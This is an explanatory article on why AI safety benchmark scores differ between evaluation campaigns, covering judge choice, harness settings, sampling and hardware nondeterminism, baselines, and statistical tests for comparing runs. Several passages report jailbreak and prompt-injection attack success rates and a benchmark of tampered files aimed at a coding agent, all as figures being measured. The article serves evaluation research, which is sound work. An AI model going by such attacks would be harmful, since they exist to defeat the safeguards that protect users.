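# Reproducing AI safety benchmark results across separate evaluation campaigns, and normalising them against a baseline

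## Safety scores, evaluation campaigns and what it means to repeat one

A safety benchmark measures how often an AI model does something its developer wants it not to do, such as explaining how to commit a crime or encouraging a user to self-harm. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a tester sends potentially harmful requests to the model, collects the responses, and has a second model label each response as harmful or not. The unsafe rate is the share of responses labelled harmful. Developers, auditors and regulators use such scores to compare models and to judge whether one is fit for release, so scores from different occasions need to mean the same thing. But the same model often scores differently when it is tested again a few months later or by another team.

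In a hypothetical example, a team tests a model in March with 300 prompts, collecting one response to each, and repeats the test in June. Both times it also tests an older model as a fixed point of comparison.

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 12 unsafe responses (4%) | 21 unsafe responses (7%) |
| Older model | 15 unsafe responses (5%) | 24 unsafe responses (8%) |

The model may have changed, since companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. The test may have changed, since a stricter second model would raise both models' unsafe rates. The rise could also be chance, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and nine extra unsafe responses in 300 are not many. The older model's rise counts against the first explanation, as a change in one model would not affect the other, but it doesn't settle the matter, because both rises could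 be luck or one company could have updated both models. Even if the test did change, it is not obvious how to correct for it. The model's rate is one point below the older model's in both months, but as a fraction of the older model's rate it rose from 0.80 to 0.875.

### From prompt to score

Every score depends on a chain of choices, and each link can differ between March and June without anyone intending it.

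A safety evaluation starts with a set of prompts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that these sets usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often use only a subset, sometimes as few as 40 or 50, with little or no record of which prompts they kept. Two teams can therefore report results on the same benchmark after using different prompts.

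Next comes the harness, the software that sends the prompts, sets the sampling options, extracts the answers and computes the score. It wraps each prompt in a chat template (the markers that show a model where the user's turn begins and ends) and may add a system prompt with general instructions. These details look like plumbing, but Beyer and colleagues showed how much they matter. They ran one automated attack, which searches for a string of text that makes a model drop its refusal, against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied only the template, the filter on what text the attack could use, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and every set-up was one that a careful researcher might have chosen. Without the system message it fell to 47%. (These figures count a prompt as broken if any of many attempts succeeds, so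 they are not ordinary unsafe rates.)

The sampling settings determine how the model turns its probabilities into text. Temperature sets the amount of randomness. With greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next word piece, which makes results easier to reproduce, but chat products don't normally work this way. Recent models add a setting for how long they reason before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the document on the August update of that model family, reports safety tests run at the lowest reasoning setting and capability tests run at the highest. Running the safety tests again at the highest setting would not repeat the original measurement.

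The judge, a model or classifier, then labels each response safe or unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, isolated this step with five benchmarks and 13 open models. They generated each response once and passed it to all five benchmarks' scorers, where a scorer is the judge plus its instructions, scale and threshold. On the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer labelled 97% of responses unsafe, while the other four labelled roughly 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same responses unsafe. Over the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved unsafe rates more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), but this held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

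A judge can also fail to return a label. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge for *HELM Safety*, a standardised set of five safety benchmarks from Stanford, and got a usable grade for only 72.8% of one model's responses, largely because the judge refused to grade harmful text. If a harness drops ungraded responses without reporting it, the worst responses are likely to be among them, and the unsafe rate falls.

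The last step, aggregation, turns the labels into one number, and conventions for this also differ. OpenAI long reported "not_unsafe", the share of responses that its policies do not disallow, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate" as its headline metric. Subtracting either from 100% gives an unsafe rate. The HELM Safety score averages two judges' grades on a scale where higher is safer, so it can't be converted exactly into a share of unsafe responses.

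### Evaluation campaigns

An evaluation campaign, or experiment batch, is a set of test runs that a team carries out together, using the same tools, settings and scorers. If a team runs a benchmark in March and again in June, those are two campaigns.

The most common reason to test a model in more than one campaign is that the developer of a newer model wants a comparison. OpenAI's August table compares two new models with four older ones. The company warns there that scores from earlier documents should generally not be considered "directly comparable", because policies, graders and datasets change. The same model name can also refer to different versions. In August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant one version in ChatGPT and an earlier one in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Kaiyom and colleagues stressed that their Claude 3.5 Sonnet results applied to the June 2024 version, not the one released that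 October.

Outside organisations also run campaigns. Kaiyom and colleagues mention that Gryphon, Apollo Research and METR tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and complain that the wider community cannot corroborate the results. Regulation adds to the demand for evaluations. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that such rules leave developers much freedom over prompts, scorers and thresholds. Academic researchers who want to compare a new attack or defence with published ones often have to rerun the old ones in their own set-up, which Beyer and colleagues consider a serious burden on the field. Developers also sometimes repeat an evaluation to correct a mistake. OpenAI revised its scores on a health benchmark nineteen days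 after publishing the GPT-6 Astra document because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

OpenAI has also published results similar to the March and June example. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave scores for the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave scores for the same two versions again. The table below compares some of these scores, converted to unsafe rates. The last row is a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's training to refuse.

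| Test | August version, first publication | August version, second | October version, first publication | October version, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 31.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Mental health | 72.7% | 74.9% | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.8% | 7.5% | 2.2% |
| Jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 3.3% to 7.4%, by category | 31.7% | 1.9% to 4.3%, by category | 15.0% |

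The large differences between the versions appear in both publications, with the October version far safer on emotional reliance and mental health. The small difference, on extremism, changes direction: the October version looks slightly worse than its predecessor in the first publication and clearly better in the second. The jailbreak figures are even harder to reconcile, since no weighting of the first set of categories could produce 31.7%. OpenAI had said in October that its new tests, for emotional reliance and mental health, might evolve, but it gave no reason for any of these shifts. Because the versions are dated, a change in the models is the least likely explanation. Neither document gives the number of prompts, so readers can't work out how much of the change is due to chance.

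### Repeatability, reproducibility and batch effects

Repeatability is how closely scores agree when the same team reruns the same test on the same model under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely results agree between separate campaigns, which may differ in team, date, harness or judge. If the team had run its March test five times in one week, the spread of the five scores would have measured repeatability, whereas comparing the March and June results measures reproducibility.

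These definitions draw on metrology, the science of measurement, whose standard vocabulary comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement* requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period. For reproducibility, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and JCGM advises stating which conditions changed and which did not. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* also describes a middle term, "intermediate precision", which covers the same procedure in the same place over a long time, with new calibrations or operators allowed. A metrologist would probably class March and June as intermediate precision. For safety scores, the distinction between one campaign and the next matters more, because judges and harnesses change between campaigns.

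Other fields define these terms differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. It uses "reproduced" when a different team gets the result with the original team's materials and "replicated" when the different team builds its own. Until 2020 ACM used the two words the other way round, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains, so the meaning of a badge depends on its date. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" for studies that collect new data on the same question. By the Academies' definitions, rescoring (applying a judge to stored responses) with the original judge tests reproducibility, while generating new responses is closer to replication.

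Some papers on AI evaluation also use "reproducibility" to mean repeatability as defined above. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of a single configuration of a tool-use benchmark as a study of reproducibility, and *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) uses the same word for the stability of a safety score over reruns. When a benchmark is described as "reproducible", readers should check whether anyone outside the original campaign has tried to reproduce its results.

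The term "batch effect" comes from biology, where laboratories process samples in batches. Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur (2016), in *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment*, define batch effects as systematic differences between batches that do not come from the biological signal of interest. *Revisiting batch effect correction* notes that identical blood samples can give noticeably different data when a laboratory analyses them in separate batches. In safety testing, a batch effect is a shift in scores that comes from the campaign's conditions and not from the model under test. A stricter judge in June, for example, would cause one. Running more prompts or repeats in June would reduce chance variation but not the batch effect, because the same strict judge would score every run.

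### What "baseline" means

The older model in the example is a baseline model, a reference model that the team scores alongside the tested one to reveal shifts in the test. OpenAI uses "baseline" this way when it compares GPT-6 Astra with "the GPT-5.6 Sol baseline". The team ran its baseline again in June, which makes it a concurrent baseline. If the team had reused the 5% from March, it would have been a carried-over baseline. The June table would then have shown 7% for the tested model against 5% for the baseline, and the tested model would have appeared to go from safer than the baseline to less safe.

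*JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for tests in which a judge compares two models' answers, repeats only part of the baseline measurement. It reuses stored answers from a reference model, called "baseline completions", but the judge reads them again each time. A change of judge therefore affects both sides of the comparison, while a change in how the harness prompts the tested model affects only that model's side.

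Elsewhere, "baseline" has little to do with campaigns. In jailbreak research, it is often the same model without the attack. Kaiyom and colleagues, for example, call a model's refusal of a plain request the "baseline model response" and compare it with the answer to the same request with an attack attached. In studies of whether AI helps people do something dangerous, the baseline can be a control group who attempt the task without the model. OpenAI uses "baseline safety evaluations" to mean a standard set of tests that it runs before release. Its documents also compare models with their predecessors, but "baseline" there describes the tests.

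### Why a few points matter

A fall from 80% to 77% on a capability test is seldom a reason to change plans, but a three-point rise in the example model's unsafe response rate, from 4% to 7%, means 75% more unsafe responses. Sampling error is also larger relative to a low rate. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 300 prompts, the standard error is 2.9 points at a rate of 50%, about a seventeenth of the rate, but 1.1 points at a rate of 4%, more than a quarter of it.

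This problem is common in published scores. In OpenAI's August table, the unsafe rate for extremism is 5.7% for the model that ChatGPT had been using and 9.4% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that this rise of nearly two thirds is not statistically significant. For attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads, the GPT-6 Astra document reports that the success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. A batch effect that added half a percentage point would barely change the first figure but would more than triple the second.

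Some unsafe rates are higher. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate for gore is 23.5% on OpenAI's current tests, which are built from conversations that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI introduced these harder tests because models had nearly stopped failing the older ones, but each time it replaces a test, the new scores can no longer be compared with the old ones.

A further difficulty is that decisions tend to be yes or no. OpenAI requires its most capable models to pass "blocking" alignment evaluations before employees can use them internally, and separate capability thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs. If the team in the example had a release limit of 5%, its model would pass in March and fail in June. If a stricter judge caused the difference, the team would hold back a model in June that it would have released in March, even though the model behaved the same way both times.

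## How much a score moves when the same test is run again

If the team from the March example repeats its test the next morning with the same 300 prompts, settings and judge, the unsafe rate will probably still change a little. The model picks its words partly at random, the server's arithmetic differs slightly between requests, and the judge may label the same text differently the second time. A gap between March and June means little unless it is larger than the gap between two runs in the same week.

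### Sampling, arithmetic and the judge

At any temperature above zero, a random early word choice can determine whether the response starts as a refusal or an answer. To measure how often this changes the outcome, Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts from two public benchmarks to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose label varied across the five seeds.

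| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 23.6% |

The first row needs explaining. Decoding at temperature zero is greedy, so the seed should make no difference.

Rounding is most of the explanation. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 when added from left to right, because each small number is lost in rounding, but to 1.01 if the two small numbers are added first. A language model computes many long sums for every word piece, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how their order comes to vary. A server groups requests that arrive around the same time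 into a batch, and the graphics processor's arithmetic routines, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that they can change which word piece ranks first when the top two have nearly equal scores. The two responses then continue from different text.

An earlier explanation for varying answers was that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab argued that running a language model usually doesn't involve the operations for which that order matters. It concluded that answers vary because the batch size changes with the load on the server, whatever kind of chip the server uses (quoted in Willison, 2025). Later papers have largely adopted this account. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that users can see variation even when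 a kernel is perfectly repeatable for a given batch, because they don't control which batch their request lands in. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, since the seed controls only the sampling. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the number and type of processors and the numerical precision also change the answers of reasoning models under greedy decoding.

"Batch-invariant" kernels fix this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how they were added to SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. vLLM, a similar program, has a setting for them. A team that tests a model through a company's API usually can't choose which kernels are used.

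Batch size seems to have a small effect on safety labels. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts at temperature zero in batches of 1 to 32. Across 15 small models, the share of safety labels that flipped ranged from zero to 2.39%. Some of those flips were probably errors by the automatic scorer. In an initial study of three models, Kadadekar read 63 cases where the label had changed and found a real change of behaviour in only 17. In many of the others, the model had refused both times in different words. Kadadekar then reran 55 unstable cases, and 22 labels flipped with standard vLLM but none with batch-invariant kernels.

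Changing the hardware can shift a model's scores considerably while leaving almost all of its labels unchanged. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) had small open models classify pictured situations as safe or unsafe, and recorded the log-odds that each model gave to "unsafe". They scored 130 cases on two graphics processors, and only 37 to 41% of the scores agreed within their tolerance of 0.05. When a model rates "safe" and "unsafe" as equally likely, a difference of 0.05 changes the probability by about one percentage point, and the largest difference they found, 0.375, changes it by about nine. The labels that the models generated still matched in 128 of the 130 cases (98%), because few cases were close enough to the threshold for these differences to change the label.

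The judge is usually a language model too, so its labels can vary for the same reasons. Larsen isolated this effect by looking at prompts for which all five temperature-zero responses were character-for-character identical, so any change of label must come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature of 1.0, gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama's responses and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5's, so a judge's consistency may depend on which model's responses it is labelling. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero therefore come from the judge, and the true number may well be higher because this check leaves out every prompt whose responses differed.

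### Prompts and repeats

Flip rates show that labels vary, but they don't show how far the benchmark score moves, because a flip to unsafe on one prompt can cancel a flip to safe on another. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, set out the arithmetic for coding benchmarks, and it carries over to safety. Each prompt *i* has its own probability *pᵢ* of getting an unsafe response. The between-prompt variance is the variance of *pᵢ* across prompts: it is large if the model nearly always fails on some prompts and nearly never on others. The within-prompt variance is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which is large if many prompts could go either way. If a team runs *N* prompts *R* times each and averages all the labels, the variance of the score is

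Var = (1/*N*) × (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / *R*)

and the standard error is the square root of this.

If the team reruns the same 300 prompts, only the within-prompt variance affects how much the score moves, because the prompts are fixed. To estimate the unsafe rate for requests of this kind in general, the team must also include the between-prompt variance, because its 300 prompts are only a sample of those requests. With safe/unsafe labels, the two variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall unsafe rate. With one run per prompt, the full formula therefore reduces to the usual standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of prompts. This is correct for new prompts but too large for a rerun of the same ones.

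Suppose the unsafe rate is 10%, the between-prompt variance 0.06 and the within-prompt variance 0.03. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Design | Responses | Rerun on the same prompts | Estimate for new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, 1 run | 300 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 300 prompts, 10 runs | 3,000 | 0.3 | 1.45 |
| 300 prompts, unlimited runs | – | 0 | 1.4 |
| 600 prompts, 1 run | 600 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

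Repeats work well for the first question but soon stop helping with the second. Collecting ten times as many responses reduces the error from 1.7 to 1.45 points, while doubling the number of prompts reduces it to 1.2 and needs only a fifth as many responses. The difference between two single runs on the same prompts has a standard error of 1.4 points (1.0 × √2), so a change of two points from one day to the next would not be unusual.

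Zhou and colleagues measured both variances for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem at temperature 0.3. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs, so even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. When they treated each model's 495 runs as independent, the interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same problems.

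Scores on one large set of agent safety tests seem to vary between runs much as they do on coding problems, even though coding problems have exact answers. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, includes four runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on each of 824 combinations of task and agent program. The attacks succeeded in none of the four runs for 333 combinations, in all four for 359, and in some but not all for 132. These counts give a within-prompt variance of 0.043 and a between-prompt variance of 0.207. A single rerun of all 824 combinations should therefore have a standard error of 0.7 points, and the scores from the four runs had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. For new tasks, the standard error of a single run would be at least 1.7 points, and more if attacks that succeed in one agent program tend to succeed in others.

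Averaging is only one way to combine repeated runs. *V³AST-Bench* also reports the share of combinations in which at least one run was unsafe. This share rises with each added run, from 52.0% with one to 59.6% with four. Scores of this kind are not comparable between campaigns that use different numbers of repeats, even if nothing else differs.

### Measurements from repeated safety tests

Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is not enough for a reliable safety assessment. This is true of individual prompts, but the total score varies less than the flip rates suggest. The most variable entry in the table above is Llama at temperature 1.0, where 23.6% of prompts changed label over five seeds. Even if all of those changes had been between safe and unsafe, a rerun of all 876 prompts would have a standard error of at most 0.9 points. Many of the changes were not between safe and unsafe.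 Over all 20 combinations of seed and temperature, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once, but only 17.8% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as unsafe, and 11.4% when it counted as safe.

Scores for a single category vary more between runs. For Llama, Larsen classed a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts. An unsafe rate for the copyright prompts alone could have a rerun error of nearly five points.

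Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, five times at temperature 0.7 on each of two small open models and on fine-tuned versions of both. The gap between the lowest and highest of the five scores was generally wider for the fine-tuned models, and they thought it was wide enough that a researcher's conclusion could depend on whether the model got "lucky". Fine-tuning made the models comply more often. If it did so by turning firm refusals into uncertain ones, it would also raise the within-prompt variance in the formula, which may explain the wider gap. The paper also reports scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82, but these come from fine-tuning one model with five different random seeds. That produces five different models, so the range doesn't measure repeatability.

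Other studies have examined how many runs a stable score needs. *When No Benchmark Exists* tests SimpleAudit, a tool in which one model questions another and a third grades the conversation. The score runs from 0 to 100, with higher meaning safer. It covers eight scenarios, so a change of one grade on one scenario moves it by about three points. The researchers ran the test ten times on each model and compared the average of a few runs with the average of all ten. For models with their safety training intact, the mean deviation dropped from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine, and the paper concludes that ten runs bring the score to within about one point. This method can mislead, because the runs in each smaller average are also counted in the average of all ten.

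That conclusion is too optimistic, because the nine runs are part of the ten. The gap between the two averages is a ninth of the omitted run's deviation from the ten-run average (8.3 / 9 = 0.9). The average of nine fresh runs would typically miss the long-run average by about 2.9 points. A comparison of two equally variable models, with ten runs each, would have a typical error of about four points, close to the smallest of the 5-to-20-point differences the tool is meant to detect. Larsen's estimates of the number of samples needed have a similar weakness. Ten responses per prompt recovered the majority label 97.8% of the time, but they were half of the 20 responses that defined the majority.

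Tests of agents are expensive, so they tend to have few cases and noisier scores. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, ordinary tasks accompanied by files that an attacker had tampered with. They ran 60 cases three times, using scripts instead of a judge to check for unsafe behaviour. The agent behaved unsafely in 25, 25 and 29 cases, a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, though three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. Jin and colleagues call the total "relatively stable", but the scores for each type of risk, with ten cases apiece, were not. One went from 2 unsafe cases in the first run to 6 in both of the others, and another went from 4 to 1 to 3. The paper also tested a defence, and the unsafe cases fell from 25 to 18. With only one run with the defence and one without, luck could account for a good part of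 that drop.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent each of 90 prompts to four models 100 times at temperature zero. A shallower test used three runs per prompt. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower with 100 runs than with three, as expected, since each prompt had more chances to fail. The estimated failure rates settled after roughly 20 to 50 runs per prompt. Failures include gibberish, which accounts for most of GPT-OSS-20B's 7.8% failure rate. Counting only harmful responses, its rate was 1.3%.

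Running each prompt 100 times helps to find prompts that fail rarely. If a prompt gets an unsafe response 1% of the time, three runs will miss the failure 97% of the time and 100 runs will miss it 37% of the time. Such rare failures matter for a product that receives the same request thousands of times a day. But 9,000 responses to 90 prompts are a poor use of money for estimating the unsafe rate on new prompts. The highest failure rate that Broadwater tabulates, 19.5% for Gemma 3N, could still have a standard error of up to 4.2 percentage points if most of the variance lies between prompts.

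### A pilot to set the number of repeats

Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per prompt. The steps below use three runs and the 300-prompt example.

1. Decide which error matters. To compare campaigns that use the same prompts, it is the error of a rerun. To make a claim about requests in general, it is the error for new prompts.

2. Run each prompt three times with the settings planned for the full campaign, and judge every response separately. Turn off any caching of responses, which would make the runs look more alike than they are, and spread the runs over the day so that the server load varies. If 300 prompts are too many for a pilot, take a random subset, not the hardest ones.

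3. Count how many prompts had zero, one, two or three unsafe responses. Suppose the counts are 256, 15, 12 and 17. That is 90 unsafe responses out of 900, or 10%.

4. Calculate the two variances. With three runs, the within-prompt variance is the share of prompts with mixed labels divided by three: here 27/300 = 9%, which gives 0.03. (With two runs, divide by two.) For the between-prompt variance, take the variance of the 300 individual unsafe rates, which is 0.07 here, and subtract a third of the within-prompt variance. This leaves 0.06.

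5. For a rerun on the same prompts, the number of repeats needed is the within-prompt variance divided by *N* times the square of the target standard error. A target of half a point requires 0.03 / (300 × 0.005²) = 4 runs per prompt.

6. For new prompts, first check whether repeats can reach the target at all. The lowest possible error is the square root of the between-prompt variance divided by *N*, here 1.4 points. A target of one point therefore needs more prompts: 900 with one run each, or 700 with three. The choice depends on cost. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, the most efficient number of runs is the square root of (within-prompt variance × cost of a prompt) / (between-prompt variance × cost of a response). If writing and checking a prompt costs 20 times as much as generating and judging a response, the answer is about three.

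7. Have the judge label the 900 stored responses a second time. Half the share of labels that change is the judge's contribution to the within-prompt variance. If 9 of the 900 change, that is 0.005 out of 0.03, and the judge is a minor problem. If the judge accounts for most of the variance, averaging several labels per response is cheaper than generating more responses.

8. Allow for the pilot's own error. With 27 mixed prompts, the estimate of the within-prompt variance is uncertain by about a fifth, and with only four it would be uncertain by half, so it is safer to plan for a higher value. A pilot with no mixed prompts doesn't prove that the variance is zero. With 300 prompts, the true share of mixed prompts could still be about 1%, which would give a rerun error of up to 0.33 points for a single run.

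## Testing whether two campaigns agree

Once a team knows how much its score varies between reruns, it can judge the gap between two campaigns. Suppose a model gives 30 unsafe responses to 300 prompts in one campaign (10%) and 36 in a later one (12%). The team may want to know whether the unsafe rate has changed, or whether the two results are close enough to treat as the same. These questions need different tests, because a test that fails to detect a change doesn't establish that the results agree.

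### The interval for a difference

The simplest comparison needs only the two rates and the number of prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of the difference as √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates. Here they are 1.7 and 1.9 percentage points, so the difference has a standard error of 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval, which is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −3.0 to +7.0 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

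The interval also includes a rise of seven points, which would mean 70% more unsafe responses. If the true rates were 10% and 12%, as observed, two campaigns of 300 prompts each would show a significant difference only about one time in eight. Each campaign would need about 3,800 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

This formula assumes that the two sets of responses are independent, as they would be if each campaign drew its own random sample of prompts. When both campaigns use the same prompts, the formula usually overstates the uncertainty, because a prompt that is hard for the model in March is usually hard in June too.

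### Pairing the prompts

A paired comparison looks at each prompt's two labels together. In the example, they might look like this:

| | Safe in second campaign | Unsafe in second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in first campaign | 258 | 12 |
| Unsafe in first campaign | 6 | 24 |

The rates are still 10% and 12%, but the whole difference comes from the 18 prompts (6%) whose label changed. With the within-prompt variance of 0.03 used earlier, chance alone would change about that many.

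McNemar's test (1947) uses only those 18 prompts. If nothing has changed between the campaigns, each prompt is as likely to have gone from safe to unsafe as from unsafe to safe. The exact version of the test gives the probability that 18 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6, which is 0.24. For a split of 14 to 4, the probability would be 0.03.

Miller calculates a confidence interval by taking the difference between the two labels on each prompt and finding the standard error of the mean of those 300 differences. With safe/unsafe labels, the standard error is √((*f* − *d*²)/*N*), where *f* is the share of prompts that changed label, *d* is the difference in rates and *N* is the number of prompts. Here it is 1.4 points instead of 2.6, which narrows the 95% interval to between −0.8 and +4.8 points.

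Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used McNemar's test to check whether more efficient ways of running a model had reduced its accuracy. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 questions from six capability benchmarks. When they repeated the same command, 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong, but the score moved by only 0.02 points. Storing part of the model's working memory at lower precision changed 9.0% of the answers between right and wrong and lowered the score by 0.79 points, with p below 0.0001. The paired standard error was 0.19 points. The unpaired formula would have given about 0.44 points, too large to detect that drop.

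Another low-precision version changed almost as many answers, 8.7%, but its score didn't drop. The score depends on whether the changes mostly go one way, so counting changed labels can't replace the test. Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided test because they were looking only for deterioration. Two campaigns can disagree in either direction, so a two-sided test suits this comparison better.

One proposed way to save money is to leave out questions whose results are unlikely to change. On one large benchmark, the results for 5,604 of 12,032 questions never changed over ten runs with some randomness added. Leaving questions out is risky when the later campaign may have a new judge, because results that never change under sampling noise can still change under a stricter judge. The unsafe rate on the remaining prompts is also no longer the benchmark's unsafe rate.

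McNemar's test takes one label per prompt from each campaign. If a campaign ran each prompt several times or used graded scores, the team can average the scores for each prompt and apply Miller's paired formula. For graded scores, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test. The team swaps the two campaigns' scores on a random selection of prompts, recalculates the difference between the campaigns, repeats the process many times, and counts how often the recalculated difference is at least as large as the observed one.

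All of these methods require stored labels that the team can match prompt by prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes an experiment with 5,000 test cases in which the researchers kept the results but did not link them across conditions, so they had to compare averages from three runs. Checking that the prompts match is also worthwhile. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) paired questions from public evaluation records only if a digital fingerprint of the full prompt was identical on both sides. Some published comparisons turned out to have no questions in common.

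### Small counts and rates near 0% or 100%

The interval formulas above rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. This approximation often fails for safety scores. If a campaign finds no unsafe responses in 300, the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) gives a standard error of zero, even though 300 responses can't prove that the model never fails. The formula also gives zero when the score is 100%.

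*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the standard intervals on simulated benchmarks with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the same results, were also too narrow. For a single rate, the paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For zero unsafe responses out of 300, the Wilson interval is 0% to 1.3%.

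Fisher's exact test is the usual choice for comparing two unpaired campaigns with few unsafe responses. It treats the total number of unsafe responses as fixed and calculates how often chance would divide them between the campaigns at least as unevenly as observed. Suppose there are no unsafe responses among 300 in one campaign and five among 300 in the next. The standard formula gives a rise of 1.7 points with p = 0.02, partly because it estimates a standard error of zero for the first campaign. Fisher's test gives p = 0.06.

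Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test tends to err on the side of missing real differences. Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates, runs from 0.1 to 3.8 points here, so it just excludes zero. When reasonable methods disagree about significance at the 5% level, as they do here, the team should treat the result as borderline and run more prompts.

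The exact form of McNemar's test handles small counts in paired data, but it cannot reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six changed labels. If five prompts change and all of them go from safe to unsafe, the two-sided p-value is 0.06. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) omits the test where fewer than five answers differed between two models. A safety category with 20 or 30 prompts will often have too few changed labels, so a non-significant result there is almost no evidence that the two campaigns agree.

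### Related prompts, and what the prompts stand for

Safety prompts often come in families, such as one harmful request translated into ten languages or combined with ten jailbreaks. If prompts in a family tend to change label together, 300 such prompts carry less information than 300 unrelated ones. Miller accounts for this with the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of prompts in the same family. On three benchmarks with related questions, clustered standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones.

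In a paired comparison, the correction depends on how strongly the changes within a family are correlated, and it can be small even when the labels are highly correlated. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 requests with ten jailbreaks each, and the changes within a request have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.7 points, about the same as without pairing. With few families, even the clustered formula is unreliable. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the families gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

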